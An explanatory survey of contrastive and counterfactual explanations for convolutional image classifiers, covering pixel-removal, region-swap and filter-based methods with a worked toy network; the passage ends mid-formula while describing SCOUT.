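# Contrastive and counterfactual explanations of convolutional image classifiers: editing pixels and editing filters

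## What the two kinds of explanation ask, and how a convolutional classifier decides

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that passes an image through layers of small, learned pattern detectors. In an image classifier, the last layer turns the result into one label from a fixed list, such as "crow" or "magpie". These classifiers are accurate, but no one can tell why they chose a label just by reading the millions of learned numbers inside them. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain the choice afterwards, usually for one decision at a time.

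A contrastive explanation explains why a classifier gave an image one class rather than another. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have made the classifier give the other class. The class the classifier gave is called the inferred class, and the alternative is called the target class, or the foil. The two kinds of explanation are closely related, and many papers don't distinguish between them, but they can identify different parts of the network for the same image. Following one image from its pixels to its class helps show how this happens.

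### From pixels to a class

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, often three by three, that the network slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a filter for a grey-scale image might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The sum is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4 over a patch that is dark on the left (0.1) and bright on the right (0.9). It is 0 over an even patch and −2.4 if the dark and bright sides are swapped. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero, so this filter detects edges that run from dark to light, from left to right. The sliding multiplication is the convolution that gives the network its name, and the grid of results for all positions is the filter's feature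 map.

Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network labels its training images correctly. After the first layer, each layer's filters run over the feature maps of the layer before, so filters in higher layers detect combinations of simpler patterns. In *Towards Counterfactual and Contrastive Explainability and Transparency of DCNN Image Classifiers* (2025), Tariq, Zia and Ghafoor explain decisions by switching filters on and off in the top convolutional layer only. They cite earlier studies in which filters in that layer tended to match abstract features and even whole objects. VGG16, a network used often in this literature, has 512 filters there.

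The top feature maps still record where in the image each pattern occurred. Global average pooling discards this information by replacing each map with its average, which leaves one number per filter, called the filter's pooled activation. A strong response in one spot can therefore produce the same pooled activation as a mild response everywhere. For example, a two-by-two map with 16 in one corner and zeros elsewhere averages 4, and so does a map with 4 in every cell.

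The last step is a weighted sum. Each class has its own list of weights, one per filter, and its score, the logit, is

logit = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where a₁ to aₙ are the pooled activations (most networks also add a constant for each class). A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all classes. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the largest logit is the inferred class. Some networks put further layers between the feature maps and the logits, and then no filter has a simple share in a class's score. Where pooling leads straight to the weighted sum, it does.

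A toy network with four filters and two classes is enough to show how the shares add up.

| Filter | Pooled activation | Weight for A | Weight for B | Adds to A | Adds to B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | | | | 5.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

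Class A leads by 5.7 to 2.7, and softmax turns a lead of 3.0 into a probability of about 95%.

### Why P rather than Q

The contrastive question comes from the philosophy of explanation. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that to explain a phenomenon is to give its causes. But everything has many causes, and most of them explain nothing to the person who asked. His later essay *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years. The government's failure to store food explains why it came in India rather than in other countries. Both are causes of the same famine, and which one answers the question depends on the foil, the alternative with which the famine is contrasted.

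Lipton's rule for choosing is the Difference Condition, which Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, made the basis of a general account of explanation in AI. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Miller's example is an image classifier that labels a picture "crow". Beak, feathers, wings and feet all support that label, but a magpie has them too, so an explanation of why the label was not "magpie" should instead cite the white colouring that a magpie would have shown. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, apply the same kind of question to the decisions of trained networks. For "why spoonbill?", the standard heat map covers the bird's body shape and colour; for "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", their method highlights the neck.

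In the toy network, filter 2 detects the beak. It contributes more than a quarter of A's logit, but it isn't part of the contrast between A and B because it contributes the same amount to B's logit. Filter 1 gives A its lead over B, and filter 3 reduces that lead slightly.

The Difference Condition requires both a cause that was present and a counterpart that was missing, but the last column of the table doesn't show the missing counterpart. Lipton borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him. The invitation explains the choice only if Oxford had not invited him too. Here, the missing counterpart is filter 4's response. Filter 4 has the largest weight for class B in the network, but its activation is zero, so its entry in the difference column is also zero. In Lipton's form, the answer is that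 the image is classified as A rather than B because filter 1 responded and filter 4 did not.

Lipton argues that explaining P is not enough to explain why P rather than Q, because what explains P against one foil may not explain it against another. Steroids, for example, may explain why a runner beat a clean rival but not why he beat another who took them. Lipton is attacking a version of a view that Dennis Temple defended in 1988, that "why P rather than Q?" means only "why is P true and Q not?" In that version, one explains P and then observes that P rules out Q. Lipton's objection applies to a classifier too, even though only one class can have the highest score. If the toy network had a third class with a weight of 1.0 on filter 1, filter 1 would not help explain why A beat that class.

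Whether the question is worth asking also depends on the foil. Miller remarks that people are more likely to ask "why crow rather than magpie?" than "why crow rather than emu?". ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so each image has 999 possible foils. Prabhushankar and colleagues found that for a picture of a bull-mastiff, most foils led to much the same answer as the plain question "why bull-mastiff?", which was the dog's face. Only a close relative such as the boxer led to a more specific answer, a difference in the snout.

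Lipton left several problems open, including what to say when there are many differences and some of them work against the others. In the last layer of a classifier, adding the differences settles this, with 3.2 for A and 0.2 against. Earlier in the network, where filters feed into other filters through many layers, the differences can't be added this way, and the methods for explaining these networks differ largely in what they do instead.

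### The smallest change that gives the other class

Lipton also describes the ideal experiment for answering a contrastive question. To find out why Smith fell ill and Jones did not, it would compare Smith with himself in a nearby possible world where he stayed well. Jones is only a stand-in for that healthy Smith. No one can run this experiment on a person, but anyone can run it on a classifier by changing a number and computing the output again.

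What remains unclear is which number to change. The question runs backwards, from a different outcome to whatever would have had to be different before it, and Lipton grants that such backward counterfactuals are vaguer than ordinary ones. A great many changes to an image would have made it a magpie. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, remove the vagueness with a measure of distance. Their concern was people on the receiving end of automated decisions, and their model case is a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000, and with £45,000 would have received an offer. Out of all the inputs that would have brought the other outcome, the explanation is the one nearest to the actual input. For a classifier f, an input x and a target class c′, the task is to

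minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = c′

where d is the distance and x′ the altered input. To solve it in practice, Wachter and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty. They minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the output they want, and raise λ step by step until the output comes close enough. This is the machinery of training with the roles exchanged. Training holds the data still and adjusts the weights; here the weights stay still and the input moves.

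The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance d. Wachter and colleagues show this on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. They ask what would bring each student to the average prediction. With plain squared distance and race held to its two permitted values, the answer for one student was to raise a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, far outside the expected range. When they divided each variable by its natural spread, the answer for the same student and network was a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1 instead of 18.3. Their first choice of distance is the sum of absolute changes, each scaled by how much that variable typically varies, because minimizing it tends to change only a few variables.

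The toy network behaves in the same way, with the four pooled activations in place of the input. Raising filter 4 by just over 2 lifts B above 5.7 and changes the class. If distance is the sum of absolute changes, this is the smallest change that works, since lowering filter 1 far enough would take a change of 3.75. If distance is straight-line distance, the smallest change raises filter 4 by about 1.54, lowers filter 1 by 0.82 and raises filter 3 by 0.20. The two kinds of explanation therefore differ under the first distance, because the counterfactual changes only filter 4 while most of A's lead comes from filter 1.

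Changing activations departs from the approach of Wachter and colleagues, for whom a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on outside facts and deliberately leaves out the model's internal state. The same formula works in both cases, since x can be an image or the state of a layer. But the result has to be interpreted differently, because a person can earn more money but has no way to raise the activation of filter 4.

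Counterfactual explanations have a problem with images that they don't have with loans. For most networks, the smallest change that alters an image's class is a set of invisible adjustments to thousands of pixels. Security researchers call such altered images adversarial examples, and Wachter and colleagues concede that the definition of one is "a counterfactual by a different name". They suggest, informally, that these images lie slightly outside the space of real ones, and conclude that x′ must come from a possible world as well as a close one. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call generating counterfactual explanations and generating adversarial examples formally equivalent, and ask why only the first seems to explain anything. They answer that a counterfactual explains only when its terms mean something to the reader, which is true of "income" but not of "pixel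 40,211". For deep networks, they think, satisfactory explanations will require some way to interpret what the hidden layers represent. This is a good reason to study filters, provided that filters do mean something.

Counterfactuals can also show that a decision depended on a feature, but they can't show that it didn't. If the nearest change that would alter a decision includes the applicant's race, the decision depended on race. If that change leaves race alone, the decision may still have depended on it, because Wachter and colleagues' method returns only some of the dependencies. Likewise, a classifier's decision may depend on a filter that a counterfactual leaves unchanged.

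### Sets that fix the class and sets that can change it

Researchers who work in formal logic drop the distance and reason about sets of features. A feature can be a pixel, a filter or an entry on a form. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define two kinds of set for an input v to which the classifier gives class c:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set X that fixes the class whatever the other features do. For every possible input x, if x agrees with v on X, then f(x) = c.
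- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set Y that can change the class. There is at least one input x that agrees with v everywhere outside Y and has f(x) ≠ c.

A set is "minimal" if removing any member would stop it from meeting the requirement. One input can have several minimal sets of different sizes, so a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest possible.

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. For a short text in a new thread by a known author, it predicts "reads". Making the text long reverses the prediction, so {length} is a contrastive set. {Thread, author} is another, because the user skips a follow-up by an unknown author but neither change is enough alone. An abductive set must include at least one member of every contrastive set, or the class could still change while the abductive set stayed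 fixed. The abductive sets are therefore {length, thread} and {length, author}. (The paper lists only the first, but the tree's rules allow both.) Ignatiev and colleagues prove that, in general, each abductive set is a minimal set that shares at least one member with every contrastive set, and vice versa, so the complete list of one kind determines the other.

Now let each activation in the toy network take any value from 0 to 10. Lowering filter 1 below 0.25 changes the prediction to B, and so does raising filter 4 above 2, but changing only filters 2 and 3 never does. The contrastive sets are therefore {1} and {4}. The only abductive set is {1, 4}, because the network predicts A whenever filter 1 stays at 4 and filter 4 stays at 0.

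"Whatever the other features do" covers every combination of their values, and even if each feature is simply on or off, the number of combinations doubles with each one added. Practical methods therefore try a single replacement value, typically a grey or blurred patch for pixels and zero for filters. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, state the strict definitions in full, but their own method lets each concept be only present or erased. They also assume, with some empirical support, that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Under this assumption, one run of the network's final part is enough to check a set. The assumption could fail for a filter like filter 3, since restoring it helps B more than A.

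The shortcut of using zero as the only replacement changes the answers. Keeping only filter 1 still gives A, by 4.0 to 0.8, and switching it off gives B, by 1.9 to 1.7, so {1} is now the only abductive set and the only contrastive set. Filter 4 no longer appears in either because it was already at zero. A method that can only remove things will not find what an image lacks, which is half of Lipton's answer.

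### Who means what by "contrastive"

The logicians' contrastive explanation differs slightly from Lipton's because it names no foil. The definition in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) explicitly treats all the other classes alike. This makes no difference with two classes, but with a thousand, the easiest way to change the classification from "crow" may lead to a class that nobody asked about. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) moves back towards the philosophers' question by computing causes for P and for Q and comparing them. Its framework also covers a version of the usual contrastive set with the fewest possible members. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid, 2025) likewise uses "contrastive" for explanations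 of one class over another. On its account, a spout may be enough to explain "teapot rather than vase" even though it does not fully explain "teapot".

Tariq and colleagues use the word "contrastive" differently again. In their abstract, contrastive explanations identify the filters that separate the inferred class from a specified alternative, which is close to Lipton's sense. In the body of the paper, a contrastive explanation uses the "minimum correct" (MC) filters, defined as the smallest set that suffices for the inferred class, with no mention of another class. This is nearer to the logicians' abductive explanation than to their contrastive one, with zero as the only replacement value tried. The "minimum incorrect" (MI) filters are defined relative to another class, as those whose extra activation would have produced a chosen alternative. Tariq and colleagues reserve the word "counterfactual"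 for these. In the toy network, the MC set is filter 1, which keeps A on top against whatever other classes the network has and so answers "why A?". Filter 4 is the MI set for class B, and a different target class could well have a different MI set.

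## Explaining by removing or adding pixels

An explanation in pixels can follow the same plan as one in MC and MI filters, giving a part of the image that is enough for the inferred class and something missing from the image whose presence would have changed the class. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presented an early form of this plan, the Contrastive Explanations Method. It uses two terms from medicine and criminology. A pertinent positive is a factor whose presence is minimally sufficient for the classification, and a pertinent negative is a factor whose absence is necessary for it. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, most likely has flu. These symptoms also fit pneumonia, so only the absence of sputum and chills rules it out. A pertinent negative is therefore the missing counterpart that Lipton's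 Difference Condition requires.

### Searching for what is present and what is missing

Let x₀ be the image, t its inferred class and δ a grid of pixel values the same size as the image. Write S_t(x) for the network's score for class t on an image x, and S_other(x) for the highest score among all the other classes. To find a pertinent negative, the method chooses δ to minimise

c · f_neg + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖(x₀ + δ) − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

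where f_neg = max{S_t(x₀ + δ) − S_other(x₀ + δ), −κ}

and δ may only add to the image, never erase.

The first term, the class loss, is positive while t leads. If t is class 3 with a score of 8, and its nearest rival, class 5, scores 6, then f_neg is 2. Adding a stroke that raises class 5's score to 9 lowers f_neg to −1, or to 0 if κ is 0. κ sets how large the new class's lead must be before widening it further stops lowering the loss. Because S_other is the highest score of any other class, the search ends at whichever class is easiest to reach, not at a foil someone has chosen.

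The next two terms keep the change small. ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of their squares. The absolute sum also makes the change sparse, because at each step the solver moves every pixel's change towards zero by β and sets any change smaller than β to zero. With β at 0.1, the value used in the experiments, a change of 0.25 becomes 0.15 and a change of 0.08 becomes 0.

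The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on digits rebuilds digits well and other patterns badly, so the gap between the altered image and its rebuilt copy grows as the image becomes less like a digit. The term penalizes this gap, which pushes the search towards realistic images.

For a pertinent positive, δ is a piece of the original image, and the network sees that piece alone on a blank background. The method minimises

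c · f_pos + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

where f_pos = max{S_other(δ) − S_t(δ), −κ}.

The class loss has changed sign because class t must now score highest on the piece. The other terms serve the same purposes as before. In both problems, c weights the class loss. The method starts c at 0.1, runs nine rounds of 1,000 steps, and multiplies c by ten after any round in which the class loss never reached its target. It keeps the smallest δ that met the target.

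Dhurandhar and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, white on black. Their classifier was a small convolutional network with 99.4% accuracy. For one image of a 3, the pertinent positive looked like a 3, and the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have made the digit a 5. In another image, adding a horizontal line turned a 4 into a 9.

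They ran the searches with and without the autoencoder penalty. Without the penalty, the pertinent positive for a 2 was a small part of its tail. With it, the tail was much thicker and more of the curve appeared. The pixels found with the penalty included all those found without it, at the same level of confidence. The extra pixels make the explanation easier to read but were not necessary for the classification.

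Every pertinent positive kept the class and every pertinent negative changed it, but this means little because the search only accepts a δ that does so. Better evidence comes from experts who reviewed invoices instead of images. For 45 invoices that another network had sorted by risk, they accepted about 90% of the pertinent positives and 95% of the pertinent negatives.

### When the smallest change means nothing

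Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that the search for a pertinent negative is close to an adversarial attack, but they point to two differences. An attack may add to some pixels and take away from others at once, while their method allows only additions in one search and only deletions in the other. Attackers also have no use for a pertinent positive, which leaves the class unchanged.

These restrictions don't always prevent meaningless changes. Jung, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks*, applied this method and that of Wachter and colleagues to MNIST, choosing the target classes themselves. Both methods turned a 7 into a recognisable 9. For harder pairs, such as 8 to 2 or 7 to 3, both produced images that the network assigned to the target class but that still looked like the original digit. Jung and colleagues give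 examples of these failures but no rate, so it isn't clear how common they are.

Changes too small to see can add up to a large effect on a class's score. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the score were a weighted sum of them, with weights of about 0.01 in size and pixel values between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score would increase it by about 15. Deep networks are not plain sums, but small changes can accumulate in them in a similar way. If a distance measures only the size of each change, an edit made of these faint changes can reach the target class while still counting as small.

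Jung and colleagues found signs of the problem in the logits. They compared 100 failed images that the network had classified as 0 with 100 training images of the same class. The failed images generally had higher logits for the digits 1 to 9 than the training images did, although 0 still had the highest logit.

Jung and colleagues' method therefore aims at the whole set of scores. It picks the block of pixels to which the target score is most sensitive and adjusts the block's values until the logits approach the average logits of real training images from the target class. It adds further blocks until the target's probability reaches 90%. Blocks of four by four pixels gave clearer digits than blocks of two by two. Without the logit condition, the method produced images that looked adversarial. Thirty people viewed 100 altered digits, 25 from each of four methods, and recognised the intended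 digit most often in the images from the new method.

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) excludes adversarial examples by defining a counterfactual as the smallest *semantically meaningful* change that produces the desired output. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) notes that attack methods can also produce interpretable counterfactuals if the model is robust to attack. If invisible changes no longer fool a classifier, the smallest change that works has to be visible. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) imitates this robustness without retraining the classifier. It passes the image through a generative model before it reaches the classifier, and the attack then produces visible changes.

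All these remedies make the explanation less faithful to the classifier. If an invisible pattern reverses a classifier's decision, the classifier depends on that pattern, and an adversarial example is accurate evidence of this. A method that permits only meaningful changes shows which of them would have reversed the decision, but it leaves out the classifier's sensitivity to meaningless ones.

### Removing whole regions

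Changing whole regions is a simpler defence, since a missing patch is easy to see. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, chose regions partly because adding pixels is straightforward for white digits on black but has a much less clear meaning in a colour photograph. (Dhurandhar and colleagues had suggested treating the most common pixel value as blank.) Vermeire and Martens therefore only remove regions.

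Their method, SEDC, divides the image into segments (patches of similar pixels) and looks for a minimal set of segments whose removal changes the predicted class. This set is the logicians' contrastive set, with segments as the features and only one possible replacement for each segment.

The search first removes each segment individually. If no single removal changes the inferred class, it takes the segment whose removal lowered that class's score most and tries removing it together with each of the others. It keeps extending the most promising set in this way until the class changes. A variant, SEDC-T, directly answers "why P rather than Q?" It ranks the sets by the target class's score minus the inferred class's score, and stops only when the target class has the highest score.

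Vermeire and Martens give the example of a photograph of a chihuahua, divided into 37 segments. Replacing two segments near the nose with the image's average colour changed the classification by MobileNet V2, a small convolutional network, to French bulldog. The search can find such a pair after as few as 73 altered images. When they asked why a photograph of a French bulldog was not classified as a chihuahua, the explanation was again the nose. A person might have pointed to the chihuahua's eyes, which are not very different from a French bulldog's.

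Vermeire and Martens compared SEDC with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that hide random combinations of segments to estimate how much each one contributes to the class. On 100 photographs of cats, removing LIME's top segments changed the class in 49% of cases, and removing SHAP's did so in 62%. SEDC's segments always change the class, because the search runs until they do. The comparison still shows that removing the segments with the most weight for "cat" often doesn't change the class. SEDC was also faster, taking 2.8 seconds per image, compared with 26 for LIME and 35 for SHAP. Its search can miss a smaller set of segments that would also change the class, but they found one in only two of the 100 cases. In two others, there were too many subsets to check.

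The method also helps explain misclassifications, for which the correct class is the natural foil. For a revolver misclassified as a pencil sharpener, SEDC-T picked out the cylinder. Across 2,121 misclassified images, it reached the correct class within 15 seconds in 86% of cases. Many of the failures were photographs of a computer mouse on a desk, which the network had labelled "desk" or "desktop computer". When everything except the mouse was removed from one of them, the network predicted "fly". Removing parts of an image can produce the target class only if the rest of the image supports that class, or if the patches happen to create support for it.

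### Sufficient, necessary and complete pixels

SEDC finds regions whose removal changes the class, but it doesn't look for a part of the image that would be enough to keep it. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, search for both. They treat each pixel as a switch in a simple causal model. The switch is on if the pixel has its own value and off if a masking value replaces it, and the outcome is whether the image keeps its class. The method needs only the network's class and confidence for each altered image. It never reads weights, gradients or activations. It looks for three kinds of set:

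- A sufficient set is a minimal set of pixels that gives the original class when the method masks all the others.
- A necessary set is a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the class when all the others stay visible.
- A complete set is a minimal set that meets both conditions.

A sufficient set can leave the network with very little confidence. ResNet50, a convolutional network, recognised a washbasin in a photograph with a confidence of 0.6, but gave the same answer with a confidence of only 0.04 from the sufficient set. Kelly and Chockler therefore add a threshold. A δ-complete set must retain at least a fraction δ of the original confidence (δ is a single number here, not a grid of pixel changes). A 1-complete set must match the original confidence exactly, and they call the pixels added to achieve this adjustment pixels. The washbasin's δ-complete set gave a confidence of 0.757,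 higher than the whole photograph did, and masking that set changed the answer to "toilet seat". Adding the adjustment pixels brought the confidence back down to 0.6, and the resulting 1-complete set covered 82% of the image.

Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a set meets these definitions is co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They use an approximation:

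1. An existing tool, ReX, ranks the pixels by responsibility, an estimate of how much each one influences the class.
2. The algorithm starts with a fully masked copy of the image and an intact copy. It goes down the ranking, revealing each pixel in the masked copy and hiding it in the intact one.
3. It stops when the first copy has the original class with enough confidence and the second copy has lost it. The pixels it has moved form the complete set.
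4. It then adds adjustment pixels until the confidence agrees with the original to four decimal places. If the confidence is too low, it adds pixels of high responsibility, and if it is too high, pixels of low responsibility.

The tests covered ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin-T (a transformer rather than a convolutional network) on three collections of photographs, including about 4,000 images from ImageNet. Computing all the sets for one image took about 6 seconds on ResNet50 and MobileNet and about 16 on Swin-T, using a high-end graphics processor. Averaged over models and collections, a sufficient set, which is enough to produce the class, contained 2,173 pixels, or about 4% of the image. A 1-complete set, which also reproduces the exact confidence, took about 53%.

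Kelly and Chockler use the term "inverse class" for the class a network predicts after the complete set is masked. It provides a foil without the user having to choose one, and it is usually close to the original class in ImageNet's hierarchy. When they masked the complete set for a colobus monkey, ResNet50 predicted "guenon", another monkey, and they conclude that the network relied on the muzzle to tell the two apart. The inverse class can also be distant in the hierarchy. For an image that MobileNet had wrongly labelled "ox", the inverse class was "moped".

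In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet50 to classify the image as "ladybug", the same class it gave the whole photograph. Revealing a few more pixels of the photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changed the class to "eft", a young newt. Restoring pixels can therefore move the prediction away from the original class, whereas Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring concepts does not. A set that suffices on a blank background may thus fail on a partly restored one. The example also shows that changes of class can be meaningless even when the pixels come unaltered from a real photograph. Kelly and Chockler do not claim that their sets are easier for people to interpret.

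### What to put in place of a removed pixel

A network takes a number for every pixel as input, so "removing" a pixel means replacing its value, and the choice of replacement affects the result. The edge filter described earlier gave 2.4 on a patch that was dark on the left (0.1) and bright on the right (0.9). Painting the dark side black (0) raises the response to 2.7, while mid-grey (0.5) lowers it to 1.2 and the bright side's value (0.9) lowers it to 0. Depending on the replacement, the dark pixels seem to count against the edge, account for half of it or account for all of it. Masking can also create evidence of an edge. The filter gives 0 on an evenly bright patch, but blackening the left column raises the response to 2.7.

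Whole classifiers are sensitive to the choice of replacement too. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, gives an example in which the model still scored the class at 0.38 after black covered most of the pixels. Black also represents absence poorly in such images, because zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image and some radiation is always present in the near-infrared. Vermeire and Martens had already warned that black has little effect in images where it is common or meaningful, and that the same problem applies to any colour chosen in advance.

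Blurring avoids an arbitrary colour but removes less information. *Hide and Seek* (2026) notes that a heavy blur destroys fine detail while a region's average colour mostly survives, and that colour from just outside the region can leak in. Blurring a flamingo would barely change the output of a classifier that recognises flamingos by their pink. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) shows that the fill can also affect whether the pixels chosen as an explanation are sufficient. Its method searches for a small set of pixels that preserves a network's internal representation of an image when the rest is heavily blurred. The set scores lower when grey replaces the blur, because the blurred colours around it had helped preserve the representation.

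The choice of fill doesn't always change the explanation. For the chihuahua photograph, average colour, random pixels and blurring all led to explanations that included the nose. But this is only one image, and Vermeire and Martens expect blurring to work best when details decide the class, and averaging when shapes do. Kelly and Chockler set masked pixels to 0 in all their experiments, so their figure of 4% might differ for another value. Their definitions also allow other fills, including a second image. The choice of fill also affects many of the metrics used to compare explanations, because they delete pixels too. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines that effect with many simple fills, including zero, random colours, noise, the average colour of the image or of the dataset, and shuffled pixels.

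The main alternative to these simple fills is to use an inpainting model, which learns to complete images with missing parts, to fill the gap with something plausible. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that masks and blurs produce images unlike any in the training data, whereas infill keeps the altered image realistic. However, the inpainting model may restore the object that was meant to be removed. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes a photograph in which the region to be removed contained three rose hips. Segments often leave slivers of an object around the edge of the gap, and these can cause the model to draw the object again. Widening the mask by a few pixels hides the slivers, so the model paints background instead. In the examples shown, the classifier's confidence then fell significantly. Explanations made this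 way depend on two models, so a poor infill can be mistaken for a finding about the classifier.

Realistic infill also doesn't specify which alternative class the image is being compared with. In *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) object that black, blurred and inpainted regions are all uninformative comparisons, so they can't explain why the classifier chose P rather than Q. Their method, CLEAR Image, takes its infill from a contrast image, which is the same picture redrawn by a generative model as the target class. For a chest X-ray that showed fluid around the lungs, the contrast image showed healthy lungs. Replacing either of two segments with its healthy counterpart left the classifier's probability of disease at about 1, so testing one region at a time would have suggested that neither mattered. Replacing both lowered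 the probability to 0.43 and changed the class to "healthy".

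## Comparing two classes with region swaps and difference maps

CLEAR Image needs a generative model to redraw a picture as the target class. An earlier method, from *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), uses parts of a real photograph of that class instead. It pairs a query image, which the network assigns to class c, with a distractor image, which the network assigns to the target class c′. It then looks for the fewest pieces of the query that can be replaced with pieces of the distractor to change the query's class to c′.

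In their opening example, the query is a crested auklet and the distractor is a red-faced cormorant. An ordinary heat map might mark the auklet's crown, slender neck or coloured beak, but the two birds share many of these regions. The swap selects the beak in both photographs. If the auklet's beak had looked like the cormorant's, the network would have favoured "red-faced cormorant".

### Swapping cells between feature maps

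Goyal and colleagues split the network into two parts. The first part, f, turns an image into feature maps that are h cells high and w cells wide, one map for each of d filters. A cell therefore holds d numbers, the responses of all the filters at one position. The second part, g, turns the feature maps into a log-probability for each class. With one row per cell, f(I) is a matrix of hw rows and d columns, and the edited version is

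f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here a is a list of hw zeros and ones, in which a 1 marks a cell to replace. P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the distractor's cells so that any of them can go to any position. The symbol ∘ multiplies each row by its entry in the list. The task is to

minimise ‖a‖₁ subject to argmax g(f(I*)) = c′

where ‖a‖₁ is the number of replaced cells. This is Wachter and colleagues' problem again, with the number of swaps as the distance.

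Trying every combination of swaps is impractical. VGG16's top feature maps have 14 × 14 = 196 cells, which allow 196² = 38,416 single swaps and about 730 million pairs of swaps. Goyal and colleagues therefore test each possible swap, keep the one that gives c′ the highest log-probability, and repeat with the remaining cells until c′ is the highest-scoring class. Two rounds take fewer than 77,000 runs of g. The result may contain more swaps than necessary, because the best first swap doesn't always belong to the smallest set.

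Their faster version replaces the yes-or-no choices with fractions. The entries of a become weights that sum to one across the query's cells, and each row of P becomes a set of weights across the distractor's cells. Gradient descent can then adjust all the weights together. A penalty on entropy, which measures how spread out the weights are, pushes them towards a single pair of cells. This search also finds one swap at a time, but it needs fewer runs of g on average.

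### An edit inside the network, by position

Later papers often say that this method changes the image. Tariq and colleagues list it among methods that "generally perturb the input pixels", and Prabhushankar and colleagues also write that it changes the input image. *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) describes it once as replacing pixel values and once as searching through features. The confusion is understandable because the original abstract describes replacing regions in the image, and the results appear as boxes on photographs.

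But the formula edits the feature maps f(I), not the image regions themselves, as Goyal and colleagues state. For simple images such as MNIST digits, they also composed pictures of what the edited query might look like, but these only illustrate the result. Because the search never changes a pixel, it can't establish that any photograph, real or altered, would produce the edited feature maps.

The method is still very different from editing a filter. Suppose the toy network's feature maps are two cells by two, so each pooled activation is an average over four cells. In the query's top-left cell, filters 1 to 4 have responses of 16, 4, 0 and 0. A cell from the distractor has responses of 0, 4, 0 and 12. Swapping it in lowers filter 1's average from 4 to 0, raises filter 4's from 0 to 3, and changes the class to B, by 6.4 to 1.7. Either change alone would have been enough to change the class,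 but the swap makes both at once, so it can't separate their effects. The swap shows where in the image the difference lies, whereas an edit to filter 4 would identify a pattern but might not show where it is.

The formula does not require the exchanged regions to show the same body part. If global average pooling comes straight after the edit, the new cell's position has no effect on the scores, so a beak can replace a wing if that swap raises the target class's score most. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) extended the method by requiring the exchanged regions to match in meaning and using several distractor images at once. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) continues this work with weighted segmentation and automatic selection of the regions to edit. The original search is now mainly a starting point for such methods.

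### Combining three heat maps

Wang and Vasconcelos wanted explanations fast enough for interactive use, so they dropped the search. Their method, SCOUT, reads the network's internal signals without editing anything. It starts from attribution maps, which estimate how much each position contributes to a score. For class p, the attribution at position (i, j) is

a_ij(h_p) = ⟨∂h_p/∂f_ij, f_ij⟩

where h_p is the class's probability and f_ij lists the filters' responses at that position. For each filter, the formula multiplies the response by the sensitivity of h_p to that response, and then adds up the products. SCOUT combines three such maps:

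d = a(h_P) · ā(h_Q) · a(s)

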